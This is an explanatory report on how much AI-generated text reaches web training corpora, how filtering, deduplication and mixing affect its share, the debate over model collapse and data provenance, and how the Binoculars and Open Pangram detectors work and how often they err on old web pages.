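# AI-Generated Text in Web Training Data: How Much There Is and How It Distorts Data Curation

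## How web pages become training data, and where AI-generated text enters

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text, most of it from the public web. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people and companies have put online a growing amount of text that a language model wrote or substantially revised. Developers who gather web pages to train a new model therefore also gather the output of older models.

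Estimates of how much text is AI-generated vary widely. *GEM* (2026), a paper on sorting training documents, estimates that less than 0.5% of one filtered collection is likely AI-generated. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI authorship on more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. Both figures could be right, because they describe different sets of text at different stages between the web and a model.

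### From a published page to a training corpus

In a hypothetical example, an online shop published a guide to descaling kettles in March 2024. A chatbot drafted it and an employee tidied it up. Before the guide can enter a training corpus, the finished text on which a model trains, a crawler has to collect it. Crawlers are programs that fetch web pages and follow their links. Many developers rely on Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived the public web since 2008 and releases a new snapshot about once a month. Its October 2026 release holds 2.16 billion pages, or 371.19 tebibytes (roughly 408 trillion bytes) of uncompressed content.

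Such a snapshot leaves out pages behind logins and sites whose owners turn crawlers away through a file named robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 9.5% of the million most visited websites disallow Common Crawl's crawler. They also found that about 55% of news outlets with a high rating for factual reporting block OpenAI's crawler, compared with about 4% of outlets with a low rating and 4% of shopping sites. If the same owners also block Common Crawl, the crawl would lose carefully edited human writing but keep the kettle guide, and so contain a larger share of AI-generated text than the web it samples. This is a conjecture, since Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not test for AI authorship.

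The next step is text extraction. Common Crawl stores the raw code of each page and also supplies a plain-text version. In the August 2026 crawl, the plain-text files total 5.84 tebibytes compressed, compared with 84.78 for the raw files (Common Crawl, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). Many corpus builders still use the raw files. The corpus for *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a Turkish language model, was built from them because the plain-text version includes menus and other boilerplate. Many pages contain little text once the boilerplate is removed. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 500 characters of main text could be extracted from only 58% of the page captures in 71 crawls.

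Filtering removes most of the remaining documents. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives counts for each stage. Its developers started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls, the last from December 2024. They removed blocklisted spam and adult sites, then documents that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols, and kept only English. This left 38.8 billion documents. The kettle guide would probably pass these filters, since chatbot prose is fluent and of ordinary length.

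The strictness of the rules greatly affects how many documents remain. In *CuraWeb*, which describes a corpus from the Chinese company Meituan, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) loosened the usual thresholds to spare technical pages. They kept 34.2 billion of 39.1 billion documents at this stage, where the conventional settings would have kept 12.7 billion. A second filter, a small model that scored writing quality, coherence, completeness and safety, cut the number to 23.2 billion.

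The next step is deduplication. The Olmo 3 team first deleted exact copies, which reduced the pool from 38.7 to 12.8 billion documents, and then near-copies, which reduced it to 9.8 billion. Finally, they removed long passages that recurred across documents, leaving 9.7 billion documents. From each set of near-copies, they kept the one with the latest crawl date. If the shop had used a chatbot to lightly revise an older, human-written guide, this rule would keep the revised version.

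Deduplication can also raise the share of recent pages in a corpus. A page that has not changed since 2015 may appear in dozens of crawls, and deduplication keeps only one copy. It removes few copies of a page from late 2024 because few crawls include that page.

Matching words misses pages that say the same thing in different words, so some developers also compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a document, and documents with similar content have embeddings that lie close together. Li and colleagues grouped pages with nearby embeddings into clusters and found some of up to hundreds of thousands of pages built on one template, such as salary calculators for each US state. But closeness is a rough guide to duplication. Even in the band of highest similarity, a simple cut-off had a false-positive rate of 37.5%, which their voting scheme lowered to 28.03%.

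Finally, developers group the remaining documents and decide how much of each group to use, which is called data mixing. The Olmo 3 team used trained classifiers to sort web pages into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality tiers. They trained many small models on different mixtures and used the test results to predict the best proportions. The resulting mixture gave science, mathematics and software a much larger share than they have on the web. Within each topic, the team dropped the worst pages and repeated the best. In one example from *Olmo 3*, the lowest-quality 40% of documents are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times.

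Other developers form their groups by clustering embeddings. If AI-generated text forms unusually dense regions among those embeddings, as *GEM* argues, it could distort the groups themselves.

### What counts as AI-generated text

The kettle guide had two authors, so whether it counts as AI-generated depends on the definition. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, found no agreed definition. The broadest one they collected includes any natural language text that a machine produced, modified or extended. That covers the guide, and it would also cover a human-written guide that a chatbot had polished or that software had translated from German. A narrower definition covers only cohesive, grammatical and pertinent content that a language model generated. Whether that includes a translation or a polished human draft is open to interpretation.

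Visokay and colleagues count text as AI-generated if a language model generated or revised it, which is close to the term's usual meaning in research on web data. "Fully AI-generated" is narrower and means text without a substantial human contribution. Translation is the least settled case, because a chatbot that translates an article writes every word of the result, but the facts, order and argument come from the human original.

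Web pages rarely state who or what wrote them, so researchers use detectors, programs that estimate from the wording whether a language model was involved. The estimated amount of AI-generated text often depends largely on which detector they use. Visokay and colleagues tested two detectors on 258 English texts that people had written together with a model, which had contributed a median of 77% of the words and word fragments. Open Pangram, a classifier trained to recognise partial AI involvement, flagged 94.2% of these texts. Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to language models, flagged 34.1%. If most AI-generated pages are similarly mixed, a survey using Binoculars will give a far lower estimate than one using Open Pangram on the same pages.

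Detectors also misclassify documents. A detector's sensitivity is the probability that it flags an AI-generated document, and its false-positive rate is the probability that it flags a human-written one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pages are AI-generated, and a detector has a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 70 of the AI-generated pages and 45 of the 900 human-written ones, 115 in all. The flag rate, the fraction of all documents flagged, is then 11.5%. This happens to be close to the true 10%, even though humans wrote more than a third of the flagged pages.

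### Before ChatGPT

Many web pages contained machine-generated text long before 2022. Site owners ran articles through translation software to reach readers in other languages, and spammers filled in templates or swapped synonyms to attract search traffic. Much of this text was clumsy or repetitive, and the blocklists and repetition rules in today's pipelines target this kind of writing.

Fluent text generators arrived in 2019 with OpenAI's GPT-2. Detectors followed within months, including GLTR, which highlights predictable wording, and Grover, which was built to catch machine-written fake news. Geng and Poibeau recount that by 2021 researchers had found that untrained people were not very good at recognising text from GPT-2's successor, GPT-3.

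However, few people were publishing such text. Visokay and colleagues treat the amount in crawls from before 2022 as negligible. To check this, they ran Pangram 4, a commercial detector, on 20,100 pages from those crawls, and it flagged two. This is good evidence that prose in the style of a modern chatbot was almost absent, but weaker evidence about machine translation, which may not resemble chatbot prose. Researchers can also use these old crawls to test detectors, because almost any page that a detector flags in them is a false positive.

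### Accidental and deliberate synthetic text

A shop's guide to kettles can enter a training corpus by accident. The shop publishes the guide to attract customers, Common Crawl copies the page along with billions of others, and nobody records that a chatbot drafted it. A developer who finds such text in a corpus does not know which model wrote it or what instructions it was given, and usually cannot say how much more there is.

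Developers also add synthetic text on purpose, and one reason is a shortage of web text. *FinePDFs*, by the Hugging Face team behind the widely used web corpus FineWeb, explains that the team had effectively exhausted the ordinary web pages in Common Crawl. Its only options seemed to be crawling the web itself or generating synthetic data, until it turned to the PDF files in Common Crawl.

Some deliberately built synthetic corpora, such as Cosmopedia, consist of new documents in the style of web pages. Others start from human text. For the experiments in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026), a language model rephrased ordinary web documents into a pool of 716,800 passages. In one version, each passage had its own source document. In another, the model rephrased each of 14,336 documents 50 times, which deliberately made the pool highly repetitive. The experimenters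 knew the source of every passage and could set the amount of repetition. Developers facing accidental contamination lack both that knowledge and that control, so results from deliberate corpora apply only partly to their situation.

One training run can involve both kinds. The Olmo 3 team kept purpose-made task data, such as question-and-answer pairs, for later stages of training and used what they call natural data for the main stage. Their crawls run to the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, so the natural data can include pages like the kettle guide.

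### Shares of pages, new pages and tokens

Even with the same definition and a perfect detector, two surveys can report very different percentages if they cover different sets of pages. The all-pages share is the fraction of all pages in a crawl that contain AI-generated text. The new-pages share is the same fraction among recently published pages only. Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, report an all-pages share of 10% and a new-pages share of 35% for July 2026.

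A crawl of 1,000 pages shows how these fit together, on the simplifying assumption that no page from before ChatGPT contains AI-generated text.

| Pages | Number | With AI-generated text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published before ChatGPT | 714 | 0 | 0% |
| Published since | 286 | 100 | 35% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The all-pages share is the new-pages share multiplied by the fraction of pages that are new, or 0.35 × 0.286 = 0.10. It can therefore rise even if authors use chatbots no more than before. If half the crawl were new and the new-pages share stayed at 35%, the all-pages share would be 17.5%.

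The figure of 286 new pages is calculated, not measured. According to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and these are not a random subset of the web. If news sites and blogs date their pages more often than shops do, the 35% applies more to news sites and blogs than to the kettle guide.

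A page that is new to the crawl is not necessarily newly published. About 0.7 billion of the 2.14 billion pages in the August 2026 crawl had addresses that Common Crawl had never visited before, but a page can be online for ten years before a crawler first finds it. An old address can also hold new text if its owner has replaced what was there.

The choice of which pages to include also affects the measured share of AI-generated text. Visokay and colleagues exclude pages with fewer than 500 characters of text because detectors are unreliable on short passages. If 10% of the eligible pages contained AI-generated text and none of the rest did, the share among all captures would be 5.8%, because about 58% of captures are eligible.

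Tokens, the words or word fragments that a model reads, are a more informative measure of training data than documents, because documents vary greatly in length. In the Olmo 3 data pool, academic PDFs account for about 1% of documents and 10% of tokens. If the 900 human pages in the 1,000-page example average 1,000 tokens each, then 100 AI-generated pages averaging 500 tokens supply about 5% of the text. At an average of 1,500 tokens, they supply about 14%. Mixed authorship complicates the count further, because a researcher has to decide whether to include all the tokens in the kettle guide or only those the employee left as the chatbot wrote them.

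## Three views of the problem

People who study training data disagree about how serious a problem AI-generated text is. Some think ordinary filtering leaves too little of it to matter much. Others think developers need to know where each text came from. A third view is that a text's quality and variety matter more than its origin. Several researchers hold parts of more than one view.

### Filtering leaves little, and curation can handle the rest

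Min, Qiao and colleagues state this view most clearly in *GEM*. They acknowledge that if AI-generated text forms dense regions among the embeddings, common clustering methods could pull human-written documents into groups dominated by AI text.

They give two reasons to think that curation can cope. First, they report that standard filters removed most of the low-quality or synthetic spam from their corpus, and they estimated with a detector that less than 0.5% of the remaining text was AI-generated. Second, their clustering method includes a penalty that grows as group sizes become more unequal, which makes a dense region less likely to absorb its neighbours.

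A developer can take both steps without knowing who wrote a document. A filter against thin or repetitive pages removes careless AI-generated text along with careless human text, and the penalty applies to a dense region in the same way whatever made it dense.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) share this confidence in curation. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, they argue that data teams are getting better at filtering and that the AI-generated text people publish is improving along with the models. They think standard practice can avoid the most widely feared failures. But they expect the human-written fraction of the available data to keep falling, and they do not argue that little AI-generated text gets through the filters.

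In the *GEM* argument, the penalty protects the groups but removes no text, so any AI-generated text that passes the filters can still reach the model. The claim that little remains therefore depends on the filters and on the detector used to check them.

### Developers need to know where text came from

Visokay and colleagues estimate that nearly a quarter of the web pages they could assess contained AI-generated text in August 2026, and that the share is rising faster than before. They argue that because developers train on such pages, earlier models increasingly shape the style and conventions of newer ones. In the extreme case, future models would write less like people and more like earlier models.

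They also expect authorship to become harder to determine, and they warn against treating a detector's result as proof. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing began reviewing its winning story after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The writer denied using AI, and the organisers had not reached a conclusion when Visokay and colleagues wrote their paper.

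Research on model collapse raises a concern beyond style. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which each generation of models produces output that pollutes the next generation's training data. Each model trains on a limited sample, in which rare things appear seldom or never. They appear even less often in the model's output, which the next model trains on.

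In *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues use hats to illustrate how rare cases can disappear from training data. Suppose 1% of people wear red hats and everyone else wears blue ones. A random sample of 20 people has about an 82% chance of containing no red hats, and a model trained on that sample might mention only blue ones. If the model's output reduces the share of red hats in the available text to 0.5%, the chance that the next sample of 20 contains none rises to about 90%.

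Real training sets are much larger, which protects all but the rarest content from being lost by chance in sampling. Something that appears in one document per billion turns up once on average in a sample of a billion documents, and can easily be missed. Shumailov and colleagues add that content can also be lost because a model lacks the capacity to represent everything in its data or because training methods introduce errors. They consider rare events important because these often concern marginalised groups and because they help explain complex systems.

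They propose preserving access to the original human data and continuing to collect text that no model wrote. They concede that nobody knows how to track AI-generated text at scale, and suggest that developers share the information needed to establish where text came from. Otherwise, they warn, developers who lack text from before language models were widely adopted may find it increasingly difficult to train new models.

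Burden and colleagues turn this warning into a legal proposal. They argue that current detection methods work poorly and that anyone can change the date on a web page, so only data collected before 2022 is almost certainly clean. Chiodo told The Register, in remarks quoted in Futurism's *Sloppy Seconds*, "Everything before the date is 'safe, fine, clean,' everything after that is 'dirty.'" Burden and colleagues compare the pre-2022 data to low-background steel, which was made before the first nuclear explosions and is valued for sensitive instruments because it lacks radioactive contamination.

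The proposal itself is less strict. Burden and colleagues call for a "data trustee", an institution that would store the remaining pre-2022 data, collect newer data and give developers fair access. They think even data from 2024 might be clean enough. They acknowledge that a central store would create privacy risks and could be hacked or deliberately contaminated. They also say the eventual harm to AI systems is uncertain, but argue for the trustee as a precaution because contamination will become harder to reverse.

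Common Crawl's older snapshots already contain part of this archive. A page captured in 2019 cannot contain text from ChatGPT, whatever date its owner later puts on it. The argument about scarcity is stronger for private material. Burden and colleagues point out that companies running e-mail, messaging and grammar-checking services hold large amounts of pre-2022 text that newcomers cannot obtain.

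Other researchers want to check a corpus before anyone trains on it. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers must assume that any large crawl is contaminated to an unknown degree. Reading samples will not reveal the damage, they say, because a model trained on such text can remain fluent while its factual accuracy declines. Their tool scores a whole corpus on its vocabulary variety, its use of rare phrases and how closely several small models' estimates of its predictability agree. It then compares the result with a reference sample from before generative AI became widespread, so this kind of screening also depends on someone having kept older text.

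### Quality and variety matter more than origin

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) call synthetic data a standard part of training. They had a small language model rewrite web pages as mathematics problems, tables, lists of questions and answers, or tutorials. For each format, they trained a new model on equal parts rewritten and original web text and tested it on 12 benchmarks.

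All four formats beat DCLM, the best ordinary web corpus in the comparison. Average scores ranged from 14.30 for tutorials to 15.31 for mathematics problems, compared with 13.77 for DCLM. Rewriting with a much larger model brought little or no further benefit in most tests. The instructions given to the rewriting model mattered most, and variety in its output mattered more than consistent formatting.

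Synthetic text did not always do well in the same experiments. The synthetic corpus Cosmopedia scored only 10.33, and most older rewriting methods did no better than DCLM. This fits the view that the content and form of a text determine its value. But like other results from deliberately produced text, these apply only partly to accidental contamination.

Schaeffer and colleagues make a theoretical argument that covers accidental contamination. They reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, some conflicting. They also found that many of the most alarming results depend on the assumption that developers delete all earlier data after each generation and train the next model only on its predecessor's output. On the real web, AI-generated text accumulates alongside older human text, and when data accumulates this way, average performance need not worsen without limit.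 They would rather see researchers study how to produce and select synthetic text that improves models.

Rickard makes a more tentative version of the argument in *the low background steel of ai*. He notes that a feedback loop between models might degrade them, but he also asks whether spell-checkers and grammar assistants have made recent models any worse. He suggests that if AI assistance improves writing in a similar way, human-only collections such as Reddit posts could become less valuable because of their mistakes and biases.

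### Where the views are compatible

The high figures for the web and the low *GEM* figure can both be right, since they describe text before and after filtering. Visokay and colleagues also write that the implications for model collapse depend on how developers weight the text in training, which *GEM* is meant to improve.

Researchers can support training on synthetic text and still want to preserve human text. Shumailov and colleagues warn against "indiscriminate" training on model output, and they found that keeping a tenth of the original data limited the damage. Niklaus and colleagues used original web text for half of their standard training mixture and generated the other half from web pages. Even Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some rare content, although they do not know how much or how quickly.

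The disagreement over archives is partly about whose interests are at stake. Schaeffer and colleagues mention setting human data aside for future use, but say this requires no further work because the leading laboratories have already collected it. Burden and colleagues see that as the problem, because if clean data becomes essential and only established companies have enough of it, new competitors cannot enter the market.

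### Four questions that divide them

The remaining disagreements are largely empirical. They concern what share of web text is AI-generated, how much of that text survives filtering, whether it distorts clustering, and whether it harms the trained model.

*GEM*'s view is compatible with a high share of AI-generated text across the whole web, as long as filters remove most of it. There would be more reason for concern if AI-generated text were common among the long, fluent and informative pages that filters are meant to keep. People who want to track the origin of text would see the problem as less urgent if the share levelled off, or if better measurements of detector errors sharply reduced the estimates.

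Those who put quality first have more reason to watch how fast AI-generated text is growing. Some of the mathematical results that Schaeffer and colleagues rely on assume that its production grows no faster than linearly. Evidence of sustained faster growth would weaken their reassuring conclusion, as would a shortage of human text so severe that developers could no longer mix useful amounts of it with synthetic text.

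**How much survives filtering?** Some quality filters were trained on text that language models had written or rated. According to *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French-English models, the DCLM filter learned to score synthetic instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations higher than ordinary web pages. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a second filter whose examples of good text included synthetic documents and documents that a language model had rated as educational.

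Such a filter could raise the share of AI-generated text. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pages are AI-generated and a filter keeps the 50 it ranks highest. If those 50 include all 10, the share rises from 1% to 20%. *Gaperon* describes an increase of about this size for leaked test questions, which the DCLM filter ranks highly. AI-generated web pages may not rank nearly as high, so the example is an extreme case.

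The *GEM* team used Binoculars, a detector that misses most text of mixed authorship. Their position would be hard to defend if a detector that also catches AI-edited text found much more AI text left in their corpus. If several detectors that work in different ways all found very little, the case for tracking the origin of text would be weaker, at least for corpora with similar filters.

People who put quality first need to know whether the surviving text is good or only looks good. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) found that reformatting documents in the style of Wikipedia reversed a popular filter's decision for about 7% of them, so that it accepted text it would otherwise have rejected. Chatbots can easily produce that style. If much of the surviving AI-generated text were poor content in polished form, knowing its origin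 would help curators spot problems that quality scores miss.

*GEM* added a synthetic corpus to web data and found that k-means, a common clustering method, grouped the mixture in a distorted way. This would matter less if AI-generated text in real crawls proved no denser than other text. The paper's own method would be a less convincing remedy if it also produced distorted groups when AI-generated text made up a realistic share of the data.

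If developers obtained nearly the same groups and weights with and without the AI-generated text, advocates of tracking origin would have to drop the claim that this text does harm by distorting clustering, but a model could still absorb the style of earlier models. A comparison with repetitive pages from before 2022 would test the importance of origin more directly. If old template pages distorted the groups just as much, repetition would be the likely cause. If varied, well-written AI-generated text still formed unusually dense regions, those who put quality first would have to take origin more seriously.

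**Does it harm the trained model?** The answer depends partly on what counts as harm. Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish a model's average error on real text from its error on rare text, which can grow while the average stays stable. The loss of stylistic variety that concerns Visokay and colleagues might not affect either measure much. Myakala and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from contamination in a small test, but accuracy on one task is weak evidence about rare knowledge or style.

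A more direct test would train models on the same crawl with and without its AI-generated text, using equal amounts of training data. If the models were clearly worse when AI-generated text made up less than 0.5% of the data, that would undermine the view that filtering is enough. Advocates of tracking origin would have to reconsider if several generations of models kept their rare knowledge and varied style while human and AI-generated text accumulated together. The view that quality matters more than origin would be hard to defend if AI-generated text produced worse models than human text of equal measured quality and variety.

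## How Binoculars and other detectors work, and how often they err on web pages

Research on AI-generated web text often uses two detectors, Binoculars and Open Pangram. Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to language models, while Open Pangram is a classifier trained on labelled examples. Both make more mistakes on web pages than their settings would suggest, and the kinds of mistakes differ between them.

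### Why predictability alone is not enough

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one, usually from among the more likely tokens. Its output therefore tends to be easier for other language models to predict than text written by people, who choose unlikely words more often.

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. A detector runs the text through a model and records the probability the model gave to each token that appears. The negative natural logarithm of that probability is the token's surprise, which is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 2.30 for a probability of 0.1. The average surprise over the whole text is the log-perplexity, and a low value suggests a machine author.

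A text's subject also affects how predictable it is. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. The prompt makes it unsurprising that "capybara" and "astrophysics" appear together, but a detector receives only the answer, and without the prompt the pairing is improbable. The answer's log-perplexity was 2.20, well above the average for both the human and the machine texts in their data, so a detector that used perplexity alone would have classified it as human-written.

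### The Binoculars score

Binoculars corrects for a text's subject by estimating how surprising a machine's own continuation of the same text would be. It uses two models with the same vocabulary. The observer is Falcon-7B, and the performer is Falcon-7B-Instruct, which is Falcon-7B trained further to follow instructions. At each position in the text, both models assign a probability to every possible next token.

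The first step is to compute the log-perplexity of the text under the performer:

log PPL(s) = −(1/L) × Σᵢ log Pᵢ(xᵢ)

The second step is to compute the cross-perplexity. At each position, this takes the performer's surprise for every possible token and averages those values, weighting each token by the observer's probability for it:

log X-PPL(s) = −(1/L) × Σᵢ Σᵥ Oᵢ(v) × log Pᵢ(v)

The score is the ratio of the two:

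B(s) = log PPL(s) / log X-PPL(s)

Here s is the text, L is its number of tokens and xᵢ is the token at position i. The symbol v stands for each token in the vocabulary in turn. Pᵢ(v) and Oᵢ(v) are the probabilities that the performer and the observer assign to v at position i, based on the preceding tokens. Hans and colleagues compute the numerator with the observer in their general description but with the performer in their tests. These formulas follow the version used in the tests.

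The denominator is the surprise expected if the observer had chosen each next token. A low score means the actual tokens were less surprising than that. Human texts average about 1, and Binoculars labels a text as AI-generated if it scores below 0.901. Hans and colleagues chose this threshold because it gave the highest accuracy on a balanced set of human and machine texts, which included news, stories, student essays and biomedical writing.

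### A worked example

In this example, a page begins "To descale the kettle," and continues "pour in vinegar". Only three tokens are possible at each position, which keeps the arithmetic short, and the probabilities are invented.

| Possible tokens | Performer's probabilities | Observer's probabilities | Surprise of the actual token | Expected surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **pour**, add, boil | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.69 | 1.08 |
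| **in**, some, the | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| **vinegar**, lemon, cola | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.97 |

The expected surprise in the first row is 0.4 × 0.69 + 0.4 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 1.08. Averaged over the three rows, the actual surprise is 0.52 and the expected surprise is 0.99. The score is 0.52, far below the threshold, so Binoculars would flag the text.

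Now suppose the writer recommends cola instead. The last token has a surprise of 2.30, which raises the average to 1.12. The denominator stays the same because it depends on the predictions, not on the token the writer picked. The score rises to 1.13, and Binoculars would label the text as human. Three tokens are far too few for a real test, but this example shows how much one unusual word can matter in a short passage.

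The division helps when a strange subject makes every continuation hard to predict, because doubling both averages would leave the score unchanged. The capybara text scored 0.73, which implies a log cross-perplexity of about 3.0, so its words were surprising but less so than expected. An extract from a Harry Potter book had a higher log-perplexity, 2.59, but a log cross-perplexity of 2.69, giving it a score of 0.97. Binoculars correctly labelled it as human.

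The correction fails for text that the models have memorised. The US Constitution scored 0.76 because it appears so often in Falcon's training data that each next word is almost fully predictable. Hans and colleagues tried 11 famous texts, and Binoculars classified three as machine-written. They note that such errors may be undesirable when removing AI-generated text from a training corpus. Standard licences and other widely copied passages could cause the same error on ordinary web pages.

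### The original tests

In early 2024, Binoculars detected more than 90% of texts from ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, across news, creative writing and student essays. It did so at a false-positive rate of 0.01% and without needing examples of ChatGPT's writing. Much of this accuracy came from the two-model ratio. On the news texts, at the same false-positive rate, Binoculars detected 95%, compared with 65% for perplexity alone and 4% for cross-perplexity alone.

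Binoculars also correctly classified 99.67% of essays by people learning English, with or without grammar corrections, whereas earlier detectors often labelled non-native speakers' English as machine-written. Asking a model to write like a pirate reduced Binoculars' sensitivity by only one percentage point.

Binoculars caught about 90% of GPT-4 texts in an existing collection, but in a small test with the March 2024 version of GPT-4 it missed 75 of 129. It also missed much of the machine text in languages that are rare in web crawls. Hans and colleagues suspected that the Falcon models were too weak in those languages.

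"Spotting LLMs With Binoculars" speculates that a pair of Falcon models can recognise the output of unrelated models because modern language models have nearly identical components and probably trained largely on Common Crawl data from similar periods. If so, the method should become less reliable as new models diverge from Falcon, which dates from 2023.

### Classifiers trained on labelled text

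Open Pangram uses a trained model rather than a fixed formula. The detection company Pangram Labs built it by further training Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on texts of known origin. The training method, EditLens, treats AI involvement as a matter of degree. Its data contain human texts alongside versions that GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama-3.3-70B generated or edited.

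The resulting classifier gives each text a score. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) classifies texts scoring below 0.16 as human, above 0.63 as AI-generated, and in between as AI-edited.

AI editing can leave most of a writer's words in place, so it may barely change how predictable the text is overall. But it does make some words much more common. In the same paper's sample, "notably" was 27.1 times as frequent in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" was 20.6 times as frequent. A classifier that takes the raw text as input can learn these word preferences, but the paper's 14 general measures of style do not capture them.

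A single score for a whole document doesn't show whether a chatbot lightly revised every sentence or completely rewrote one paragraph. *MixDetect* (2026) therefore estimates the extent and the intensity of editing separately, word by word, and multiplies them to get the overall amount. That product closely tracks the EditLens score, with rank correlations of 0.913 and 0.939 in two tests, so a mid-range EditLens score could describe either kind of document.

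Pangram's commercial detector divides a text into short windows and labels each one. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) used version 3.3 to classify books by the share of windows not labeled human. This gives more detail than a single verdict, but *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that such a percentage is the detector's output, not an independently established share. The documentation for version 4.1 places AI translations outside the detector's scope, so a survey using that version would be a poor guide to machine-translated pages.

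Any classifier may struggle with text unlike its training examples. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built the *RAID* benchmark to test this. It contains more than 6 million generated texts from 11 language models in eight domains, including versions altered to evade detection. Unfamiliar models, changes in how words are sampled from a model, and deliberate alterations easily caused errors in the 12 detectors tested, though many of their makers had advertised accuracies of 99% or more.

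RAID consists largely of text that a model wrote by itself. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) introduced *AITDNA*, a collection of texts that people wrote together with a language model in realistic conditions. No detector was consistently the best across the paper's datasets and definitions of AI text. A detector's rank on one benchmark is thus a weak guide to its rank on web pages, where the mixture of pure, edited and translated AI text is unknown.

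### Estimating a share without labelling documents

Researchers surveying the web only need to know how many pages contain AI-generated text, and word-frequency estimators can work this out without classifying individual pages. Suppose "notably" appears in 1% of human-written pages and 11% of AI-generated ones. If it appears in 3% of the pages in a crawl, and those two rates still hold, then 20% of the pages are AI-generated, because 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%.

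Real estimators combine many words. Visokay and colleagues recount that Liang and colleagues used such a method to estimate the share of scientific abstracts that language models had modified. Abstracts suit the method because they have a standard form and many predate ChatGPT. The web is harder because its mix of subjects changes from crawl to crawl, and a change in subject could be mistaken for a change in authorship. Estimates may also be wrong if people pick up chatbots' favourite words or a new model stops using them.

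SynthSentry, the corpus-screening tool from Myakala and colleagues, also judges a collection as a whole, but it does not estimate a share. It combines its three numbers, for vocabulary, rare phrases and agreement among small models, into one distance from clean reference text:

D(C) = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

Here f is the list of three numbers for the collection C, and μ is the average of those numbers in the reference text. Σ is a table of how much each number varies in that text and how the numbers vary together. D(C) is therefore large only if a collection's numbers differ from the average by more than those of clean text usually do. A curator can rank collections by D(C), but a value of 6 does not mean twice as much AI-generated text as a value of 3.

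The tests so far are tiny. In the main one, Myakala and colleagues built 36 collections of 20 documents each from eight human-style sentences and six repetitive templates. The score had a rank correlation of 0.930 with the true amount of contamination. Vocabulary variety alone did better, at 0.969, probably because the templates were so crude. Myakala and colleagues have not yet run their planned comparison with Binoculars.

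The reliability of a detector's false-positive rate depends on the human text used to set its threshold. In one test with a target rate of 5%, a threshold based on only 15 clean documents wrongly flagged 21.1% of the legal, clinical and encyclopedic samples. A threshold based on a separate set of 100 documents reduced this to 4.4%.

### False positives on old web pages

The most informative evaluation for web data comes from Visokay and colleagues, who considered five detectors and chose Binoculars and Open Pangram for their survey. For English, they set both detectors so that each flagged 1% of the human texts in part of the EditLens collection. They did not use Binoculars' original threshold of 0.901.

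Binoculars flagged 3.0% of 1.34 million English-only pages from crawls before 2022, and Open Pangram flagged 4.5%. Practically every flag on pages this old is an error, so the false-positive rates were 3 and 4.5 times the intended 1%.

| English pages from before 2022 | Binoculars | Open Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 500–900 characters | 6.9% | 3.7% |
| 900–1,800 characters | 3.4% | 2.2% |
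| 1,800 characters or more | 1.3% | 5.9% |
| .com | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| .org | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| .net | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| .gov | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| .edu | 4.9% | 2.2% |
| Other domains | 3.0% | 3.0% |

Binoculars did worst on short pages, as expected, because its score is an average over tokens and a few predictable phrases can decide the average when the text is short. Open Pangram did worst on long pages and commercial sites. Its errors also clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates trigger it. On pages where Common Crawl detected both English and another language, Open Pangram flagged 28.5%, compared with 2.8% for Binoculars. Such a page may be entirely in English apart from a menu or footer.

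To check whether Open Pangram had found real machine-written text in the old pages, Visokay and colleagues ran the commercial detector Pangram 4 on a random sample of them. Pangram 4 flagged none of the 1,593 pages in the sample that Open Pangram had flagged, so those were almost certainly false positives.

When AI-generated text is rare, deleting every page a detector flags can remove more human writing than AI writing, even if the false-positive rate is only 3%. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pages are AI-generated and the detector catches 73 of them. At a 3% false-positive rate, it also flags 297 of the 9,900 human-written pages, so about 80% of the flagged pages are human-written.

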